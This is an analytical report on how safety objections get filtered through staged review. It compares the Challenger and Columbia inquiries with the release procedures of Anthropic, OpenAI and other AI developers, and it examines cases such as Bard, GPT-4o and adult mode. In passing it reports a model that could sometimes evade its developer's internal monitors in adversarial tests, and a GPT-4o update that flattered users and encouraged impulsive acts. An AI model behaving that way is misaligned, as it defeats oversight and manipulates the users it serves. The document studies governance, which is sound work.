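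The Board's most direct finding about staging was that managers learned less about problems at each stage of the flight readiness review, which was still in use in 2003. This happened partly because presentations had to get shorter and partly because each level had to produce a consensus. The Board added that a process built on consensus, verified by everyone's signature, "in effect renders no one accountable". The finding supports the claim that levels of review can filter out doubts even when people follow the procedure. However, it is a judgement based on documents and interviews, and the Board did not measure how much information was lost at each stage.

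### What two accidents can show about ordinary reviews

On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked for a link between cold and O-ring damage by comparing only the flights that had suffered damage. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees, so the managers saw no pattern. The Commission included the flights without damage in the comparison. All 4 flights at 63 degrees or below had suffered damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

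Accident inquiries tend to have the same gap in their data as those managers did, because they study the flights that failed. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle's 113th. If a serious objection failed to reach senior decision-makers before only the two flights that ended in disaster, a lost objection would look like a very strong sign of danger. If the same thing happened before 60 flights, including the two disasters, then 58 of them landed safely and a lost objection was usually harmless. In either case, an inquiry into the two accidents alone would find a lost objection before each one.

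Investigators also know which part failed, so they know which memos to look for. In 1983 Weeks thought that the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had", and he had many other concerns. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared flying with known O-ring damage to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison makes sense only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill him. The Board's own history may oversimplify the record. The Board wrote that NASA first gave the booster joint its most serious rating and later lowered it, but the Commission described only the change to the more serious rating, after which some documents kept using the old one.

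A little evidence comes from flights that ended well. The Commission read the O-ring papers for every shuttle flight, and the cut from 18 pages to one came before a flight that returned safely, so short, reassuring summaries were not unique to Challenger. But the Commission chose to follow the O-rings because they had failed, and the same reviews passed on other warnings. When engineers found faulty wiring and cracks in a part of the fuel system, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months, until it had corrected the problem. Gerard Elverum, an aerospace executive who sat on a NASA safety panel, told the Los Angeles Times that the many launch reviews he had attended seemed excellent.

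The two accidents show that a staged review can hide a serious disagreement from decision-makers, even in an organisation that asks for objections. They can't establish how often this happens, or how many of the lost objections are right. Rockwell's warning about the ice is probably closer to the ordinary case. It had weakened by the time it reached Aldrich, he launched anyway, and the Commission found that the ice had not caused the accident. The inquiry that asked Petrone what he had meant took place only because the O-rings failed.

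## Who signs off on safety at AI developers, and what each level is shown

NASA had written rules about what each level of review should report, but Lawrence Mulloy didn't tell Level II about the launch constraint on the booster joints. A written procedure can show where an objection must be included in the papers and where someone can choose to leave it out, but it can't prove that objections reach senior decision-makers.

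Some AI developers publish these procedures in much more detail than others. One way to compare them is to follow the objection from the invented company through each, where two of ten evaluators oppose a release because nobody has tested the patch against reworded prompts.

### Anthropic's four steps

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Each report goes through four steps:

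1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks other staff for feedback, and usually asks trusted outsiders too. It may use the staff's comments to revise the report.
3. The report, the internal feedback and any external feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy.
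4. They then share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors.

This is better in one important way than the invented chain, where each level replaced the paper below it with a shorter one. At Anthropic, the internal feedback is supposed to accompany the report to the board, so the drafters can't keep a comment from the chief executive just because they disagree with it.

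### Where redrafting can absorb an objection

Suppose the two evaluators comment on the draft. Anthropic asks staff to look mainly for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. An evaluator who answers that request will probably write "The report should mention that nobody has tested new wordings" rather than "I oppose release". The drafters can satisfy the first comment by adding a sentence, but they couldn't resolve an objection to release by redrafting the report.

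Once the drafters add a sentence in response to the evaluators' comment, the comment refers to an earlier draft. A chief executive who reads it next to the final report will see that the evaluators pointed out a gap and the drafters apparently filled it. The policy doesn't require the drafters to ask the evaluators whether the new sentence changed their minds.

It is also unclear what the executives receive as "the internal feedback". If staff leave 60 comments and the drafters revise the report to address 55 of them, the executives might get all 60, a summary, or only the five that are still open. Sending only the open comments would save the most reading, but it would leave out the evaluators' objection entirely if the drafters believed they had dealt with it.

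Anthropic revised this part of the policy in April 2026. The changelog for version 3.1 lists three changes, which the company calls mostly clarifications, and one of them concerns "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". On its website, Anthropic (2026) explained the other two and otherwise mentioned only "smaller edits for style and clarity". The omission was probably innocent, but the omitted change matters more than the other two to anyone interested in concealed disagreement.

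The drafters are right to revise in response to feedback, because a report that left 55 good corrections unmade just to preserve a record of who disagreed would be worse. The weakness is that they also judge whether they have answered objections to their own work.

An objection can also disappear before there is a draft to comment on. If the two evaluators are among the experts who write the assessment, their group has to produce a single text, and the policy includes no step for recording where the experts differed.

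### Decisions outside the cycle

Anthropic doesn't write a new risk report for every model it releases. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy applies the four steps to risk reports but not to these separate analyses. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, but nothing guarantees that the officer will be given staff comments.

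For some powerful models that Anthropic uses internally, the next risk report must describe how the company decided to deploy them and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in which Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews part of the risk assessment. Claude has no career to put at risk by disagreeing, but Anthropic both wrote the assessment and trained Claude.

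### What Anthropic's board sees, and when

The board and the Trust usually learn of an objection after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. If the two evaluators' comment has survived, directors can read it and ask questions, but acting on it would mean reversing a decision already made. By the strict definition used here, an objection that arrives afterwards was concealed from the board at the time, if the board counts as a decision-maker. Under this procedure it mostly does not, because Anthropic has given the decision to two executives and the board oversees them.

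The one exception concerns marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for arguing that its own models add little risk because competitors' models already pose the same dangers. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust have to approve the report explicitly. The exception makes sense, since almost any release looks acceptable next to a sufficiently reckless competitor's. But the policy gives judgement calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would presumably decide whether the argument's role was "major", and therefore whether the officer's own approval was enough.

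Anthropic asks an external reviewer to state in writing whether it disagrees with any key claim, and why, and to publish the answer. The reviewer can't disclose confidential information but is otherwise free to criticise both the report and the company's conduct. Anthropic's internal reviewers have no comparable right to issue a signed statement of disagreement.

The evaluation organisation METR used this kind of freedom in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. Readers could see exactly where METR and the company disagreed, but only months after the executives had approved the report. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and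 the Trust receiving it, and are asked to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board's.

A report must be externally reviewed if it covers models above the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an external review, and it must approve the reviewer. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expects from future models, and that the day before the filing it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The filing may therefore not yet make external review compulsory for any particular report.

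At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, which gives the two evaluators, or colleagues who know them, a chance to notice that their objection was left out. Until July, the company promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

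### OpenAI's three bodies

OpenAI described its safety approval process in the *Preparedness Framework*, which it last revised fully in April 2025 and began rewriting in August 2026. Under the 2025 version, specialists write reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several parts of the company, reviews these reports and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

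The evaluators' objection has to pass through the specialists' report and then through the group's recommendation. The framework doesn't require the group to attach a dissenting statement from one of its members or from an evaluator two levels down. The group also can't stop a release by failing to agree. The first version of the framework, from 2023, explicitly allowed company leaders to decide without the group.

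The committee has the most formal power of any body in the chain. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt a release it finds unsafe. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, Peters, in The Verge, quoted the company as saying that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

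So the committee learns of safety concerns from the people whose decision it oversees. They could describe the patch and the plans for more testing without mentioning that two evaluators wanted to wait. Directors can demand further reports, but they would need some reason to suspect that something had been left out.

Anthropic's board is supposed to receive the staff's comments, but usually after the decision. OpenAI's committee hears about a major model early enough to delay it, but OpenAI doesn't promise to show the committee the staff's comments.

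The people in OpenAI's chain also changed a good deal in 2026. In July, the company split its Preparedness team, which had done much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Splitting a team might help an objection because a second manager could take it up. It could equally add a hand-over, or leave each manager assuming that the other had passed the objection on. A new manager is also less likely to know which evaluator tends to be right.

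### The Astra decision

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best recent test of whether a warning can stop work at the company. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to test results from the previous few days and to "expert assessments". The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

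Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. The pause was still partly in force on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Astra's workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training, was also on hold.

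OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since early August, so the two-day gap does not necessarily mean that the final review was rushed.

The episode counts against the most pessimistic view of staged review. Within days, evidence from testers reached people with the power to act, and they acted on it despite some downsides. But this evidence was easy to pass on. The framework already defined the threshold and what should happen if it was crossed, so nobody had to persuade an executive that the result was important. Our two evaluators have no such threshold to cite, only their judgement that a patch is too narrow.

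OpenAI's public account doesn't show whether anyone still objected when the company released Astra. The release statement, *Safety overview* (2026), makes seven points about safety, some of them unflattering. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in adversarial tests. But the statement attributes nearly every judgement to "we" and mentions neither the advisory group nor the board committee, so readers can't tell whether the committee cleared the release or whether any reviewer thought these findings were a reason to wait.

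Later that month OpenAI held back another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. If that is right, senior decision-makers heard the researchers' judgement this time and not only a test result.

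These cases have the opposite bias from the shuttle inquiries, which looked at flights that failed. Outsiders hear about warnings at AI companies mostly when a company acts on them and says so publicly, so they would not learn of a warning dropped at the second level unless something went wrong or someone disclosed it.

Staff may also be unwilling to put objections into the review chain at all. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee, the advisory group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, staff had previously been able to disagree openly, but the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an obvious interest in that account. But even if it is unfair, if a few evaluators believed it, the specialists' report would contain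 fewer objections and everyone above them would see a little more agreement.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes further safety measures that OpenAI published on 18 November for research, internal deployment and public release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. How much protection that mechanism provides depends partly on who is authorised to give the order and whether that person has heard from the people who are worried.

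### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too, though most of these contain less detail about who decides. The companies revise these documents often, so the descriptions below apply to particular versions.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 is the clearest of the four. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive documentation of the model's capabilities before and after safeguards, along with a recommendation making the case that the model is safe enough to deploy and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not require a corresponding case against deployment.

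The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, but did not make clear which of them would settle a given dispute.

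Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, left the decision to senior leaders, who would draw on an assessment of the risk that remained after safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 described plans to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyber attacks and loss of control, but did not name a final decision-maker for releases.

| Developer | Final decider | Must objections go up in the objector's own words? | When the board sees them |
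|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usual case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, but internal feedback goes up in some form | After the decision |
| Anthropic, when comparison with competitors plays a major role | The same two, plus approval by the board and the Trust | No, but internal feedback goes up in some form | Presumably before it approves |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | No | Leaders brief a board committee before major releases, with no promise to include objections |
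| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | No | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | No | Not stated |
| Meta | Senior leaders | No | Not stated |
| xAI | Not named | No | Not stated |

The column of "no" answers covers only what the companies have promised in public. Any of them might routinely circulate signed objections and see no reason to put the practice in writing. But an unwritten practice is easy to drop when a launch is late, and outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to it.

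### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, divides up responsibility further than most of these frameworks do. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter separates four jobs: overseeing how the company handles severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and checking that the arrangement works. A board committee or an independent council can provide the oversight, while executives such as the head of research own the risks. The executive in charge of support and monitoring should not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. A company that follows this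 pattern can presume it has met the code's requirement, but it may divide the work differently to suit its structure.

Anthropic's arrangement shows how the third job can overlap with the second. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, co-founder Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 while also serving as chief science officer, taking over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Somebody in that position understands the models very well and has the standing to stop a release, but would also be reviewing work he helped to direct. The appointment needn't conflict with the code, because the company could give the monitoring job to a different executive.

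The code also asks companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk. One sign of success it mentions is staff reporting in an anonymous survey that they feel comfortable raising concerns. This could help the evaluator who kept quiet in the meeting. It would do less for the one who wrote a page to the lead author, because he was comfortable enough to object and his objection still got lost. The code doesn't require his page to reach the overseeing committee before a release.

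### Whether the head of safety should have a veto

Under most of these procedures, the people responsible for safety advise and someone else decides. One reform would be to give the head of safety a veto. An executive could then no longer release a model after only skimming a recommendation, because the release would also need the head of safety's approval. If the head of safety withheld it, the executive would have to find out why in order to get it.

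Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the risk report, which suggests that either can block it. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer.

A second approval can help a lot if it is independent. In the example based on Sah and Stiglitz's model, it cut unsafe approvals from 30% to 9%. The usual objection is that a chief executive who can be vetoed will choose the veto holder more carefully, and will pick someone the veto's supporters would not want.

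Suppose delaying a release by a month costs the company $10 million. One candidate for head of safety is cautious and would want to delay three of the ten releases planned each year by a month each, while an easygoing candidate would want to delay only one. If the head of safety only advises, the chief executive can appoint the cautious candidate, hear the warnings and overrule those she finds unconvincing. If the head of safety has a veto, appointing the cautious candidate costs the company an extra $20 million a year. This gives the chief executive a financial reason to choose the easygoing candidate, from whom she would hear fewer warnings.

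The veto is still useful in that case. If the easygoing head of safety approves 70% of unsafe models, and judges them independently of the first reviewer, 21% of unsafe models get past both (0.3 × 0.7). This is much worse than the 9% that would get past two reviewers as strict as the first, but better than the 30% that get past the first reviewer alone. The reply is decisive only if the chief executive can find someone who will sign everything.

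The night before Challenger's launch suggests a further problem, which arises even without a new appointment. George Hardy would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Morton Thiokol in effect held a veto. Thiokol's managers then came under pressure to approve the launch, and once they gave in, their formal approval made the engineers' disagreement harder to see. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive and owns shares in the company could be in much the same position as those managers.

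Much therefore depends on who can hire and fire the person who holds the veto. NASA now funds its technical authorities separately from the projects they oversee, and Anthropic already lets its Trust approve outside reviewers. If the board or the Trust also had to approve the appointment and dismissal of the head of safety, the chief executive would find it harder to pick someone pliable. A weaker power might work nearly as well. The head of safety could send a disputed release to the board, which would have to decide before the model was released. The chief executive would then lose less by appointing someone cautious, since the board could still approve the release.

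But a veto mainly stops executives from overriding objections they know about, and does much less to reveal disagreement they haven't been told about. If the head of safety sides with the eight evaluators who trust the patch, she will sign, and her signature will probably reassure the chief executive more than an ordinary recommendation would. The two evaluators who broke the safeguard would then be one level further from anyone who might ask them about it.

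## Objections raised before AI product launches

News reports, sworn testimony, one company's admission and a resignation statement show roughly what happened to a few objections inside AI companies. This is much less evidence than the shuttle inquiries had. Outsiders cannot compare what the objectors wrote with what the decision-maker read in any of these cases, so they cannot sort some of the cases with confidence.

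### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. According to a New York Times report summarised by Business Insider India, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had worried that Bard made false or dangerous statements and had recommended in a risk evaluation that Google block the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed that recommendation and played down the risks.

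Bloomberg's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, differs slightly in that its sources said Gennai overruled the evaluation. A manager who overrules two reviewers can still tell the next level that they disagreed with her, but if she deletes their recommendation, the next level probably won't learn of the disagreement.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leads, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

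Both accounts could be true, because an editor can add several risks to a document and also delete the sentence that advises against launching. In that case, the committee would have known the reasons for the objection, perhaps in more detail than the reviewers had given. The disagreement would still count as concealed under this report's definition, because the committee would not have known that the two reviewers thought Google should not release the product.

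It is reasonable for reviewers to describe risks and for the committee to weigh them against the benefits, and one could defend the edit on those grounds. But the committee still loses useful information, since people who would launch and people who wouldn't can list the same risks.

The committee may have known anyway that staff had doubts about Bard. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. A committee member who saw it would not have learned from it what the two reviewers had concluded.

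The Bard launch looks more like concealment than any other case here. But the claim that Gennai cut the recommendation rests on anonymous sources, and she disputes the impression it gives. Without both versions of the document, outsiders can't tell what the committee knew.

### OpenAI and Microsoft's safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Disputes about it mostly concern whether certain models were reviewed at all, and whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues and directors the truth about that.

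In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Another, Tasha McCauley, gave a similar account under oath, Courthouse News reported, but in hers Altman claimed that all three had been submitted, tested and reviewed. The accounts differ slightly, because a safety board can review something without approving it.

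The directors also found out late that Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT before it had passed a compulsory safety review. According to the New Yorker, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing. McCauley heard about it from an employee who pulled her aside as she left the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the episode as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023.

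Toner and McCauley took part in that dismissal, so they have an interest in showing it was justified. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner had already accused Altman of repeated dishonesty.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, came up at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether this was true as she understood it, Murati said it was not (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

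Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness said that no board could accept such conduct, but the expert was assuming that Molo would prove his facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The testimony is therefore not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described the episode in a 2023 memo to the independent directors. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, he said he had heard the story from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. A director who had heard the story from both Murati and Sutskever could easily have counted two sources when there was only one, and an executive can overestimate the value of ten approvals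 in a similar way.

OpenAI's lawyers rejected Musk's allegations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, the company argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

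The GPT-4 Turbo case therefore cannot be settled. Even if Murati is right, it would be an odd example of concealed disagreement, because the reported testimony is about whether the model needed a review and doesn't identify anyone who thought the model was unsafe. Skipping a review can prevent a disagreement from arising, but the directors may still get the same false impression. If they hear that a safety board approved three enhancements, they will assume that specialists examined all three and were satisfied.

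### The GPT-4o update

The evidence is better for OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, because the company published an account of its decision. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version.

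OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks done before the launch. The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Experienced OpenAI staff also spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests that could have blocked OpenAI's update measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but the people who tried the model did not explicitly flag it, partly because some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

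The A/B test was poor evidence on this point, because people often like flattery. OpenAI thinks the update may have become sycophantic partly because it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test to judge the update. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore have contributed to the sycophancy and also helped the update pass the test.

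A vague remark from testers can be much better evidence of sycophancy than a precise A/B test result, as some invented figures show. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 95% of sycophantic updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 80% of sound ones. A good result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic only slightly, from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose testers say "slightly off" about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. If they say it about an update that also did well in the A/B test, the chance rises from 12% to about 44%.

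How much weight a tester's objection deserves depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out to be fine. If they say "slightly off" about half of all sound updates, their remark raises the chance that an update is flawed only to about 14%, and a company that took every such remark seriously would rarely release anything. OpenAI's account doesn't include the testers' record on earlier updates, so readers can't tell whether ignoring them was foolish or whether their doubt stands out only in hindsight.

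Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. It adds that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky, because testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. An executive who sees one uneasy remark among hundreds of good scores will naturally go with the scores. But if none of the scores measures sycophancy, even hundreds of them are little help in detecting it.

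By OpenAI's account, the decision-makers knew of the testers' warning and launched anyway. The account is first-hand, and a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. However, OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision, and doesn't say whether any tester wanted to stop the launch. "Slightly off" may be the testers' own wording, or someone may have softened a stronger objection, which would have hidden part of the disagreement.

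OpenAI has since promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as problems that could block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. A similar commitment could help the two evaluators in the hypothetical company, whose belief that the patch is too narrow is also a qualitative judgement, but only if their objection reaches someone who can block the release.

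### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an outside council of experts on well-being, from fields such as psychology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company and asking questions, so its members could not block anything. Hours later, according to The Decoder, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not told his staff in advance.

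Members of OpenAI's advisory council expressed strong reservations about allowing X-rated conversations in ChatGPT. In January 2026 they met company representatives and learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, describes them as "unanimous—and furious". They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the sexual content. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

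The system meant to keep minors out had at one point mistaken them for adults about 12% of the time, according to the Journal's sources. Roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could let in up to 12 million of them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. She added that the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and planned to monitor the long-term effects.

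In early March OpenAI postponed the feature. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, as quoted in Tom’s Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Journal's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

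OpenAI already knew of its advisers' reservations, so the decision that the council heard about in January looks like an informed override. But the published accounts don't establish exactly what Altman himself had heard. The override didn't last, and the objections may have contributed to that, although investors were also worried and the company gave other reasons.

The case reveals little about staged review because the council objected to the company directly, not through several levels of summary. Its members were also unanimous and worked outside the company. An employee who objects is in a weaker position. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, objected to adult mode and later lost her job. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI says the dismissal was related to an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not to her opposition.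 Whatever the reason, her dismissal may have discouraged colleagues from objecting.

### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had taken second place to products.

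Part of the disagreement was about computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of what it had secured by 2023. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker, in passages quoted by thezvi, that the real figure was between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

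Senior leaders knew about this disagreement, and Leike described it under his own name. His account gives only one side, and he was explaining why he left. The disagreement was about how the company divided its resources over many months, so leaders did not override him at any single launch.

The same article describes a smaller episode that is more directly relevant to false agreement. In early 2024, staff learned that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip-making venture. He insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike wrote to urge him not to falsely suggest that the teams had approved the effort. Someone at that meeting could easily have taken "looped in" to mean that the safety teams agreed.

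### Which cases become public

| Case | What the decision-maker knew | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | A list of risks, but perhaps not the advice to block the launch | Anonymous sources and the manager's reply | Not determinable, but may be concealed |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed | Murati's sworn testimony | Not determinable |
| Leike, 2024 | That he disagreed, and why | His signed statement and press interviews | Known at the top |
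| GPT-4o, 2025 | That some testers had doubts, but perhaps not how strong these were | The company's own account | Informed override |
| Adult mode, 2026 | That the advisers had strong reservations | Anonymous sources and the company's replies | Informed override, later reversed |

None of the five cases is proven concealment, and in three the company's leaders knew that people disagreed. This is some evidence against the idea that executives at AI companies go ahead with risky plans mainly because nobody tells them about objections. Better channels for dissent would have done little for Leike, who had already complained to the chief technology officer.

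Internal documents might settle the two doubtful cases, but people can dispute the documents too. The New Yorker reported that Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, voted against the company's new profit-making structure. A lawyer warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining. If Karnofsky did vote no, anyone who relies on those minutes will think the directors agreed more than they did.

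This small sample doesn't show that concealment is rare, because an objection becomes public only if someone knows what happened to it and is willing to talk. Leike knew whom he had argued with and what they had answered. The evaluator in the invented company who wrote a page to the lead author may never learn that it was cut to a few words before it reached senior decision-makers, so he has much less to tell a reporter.

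Suppose AI companies release 100 products despite an unresolved disagreement, and senior decision-makers know about the disagreement in only 50 cases. If 10% of the known disagreements leak but only 2% of the concealed ones do, outsiders will hear about five informed overrides and one concealment. They might reasonably guess that decision-makers know about disagreements five times out of six, when they actually know half the time. Leaks could instead overstate concealment if people who discover that a manager hid their objection are angry enough to leak more often than people who lost an argument.

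Disagreements that ended badly are also more likely to leak than those that ended well. If two evaluators object to a release, get the extra month of tests they wanted and change their minds, neither has any reason to call a journalist. Companies' own accounts have a similar gap. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update because the update failed in public, and would have had little reason to mention them if users had been happy.

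Lawsuits bring out documents and sworn testimony that leaks rarely provide, but lawyers choose what to look for. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence that Altman was dishonest, so they had no reason to ask about launches he delayed because someone on his staff was worried. They also had no reason to expose disagreements at Musk's own company. Four of the five cases here come from OpenAI and none from xAI, even though a former OpenAI employee named Campbell conceded under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

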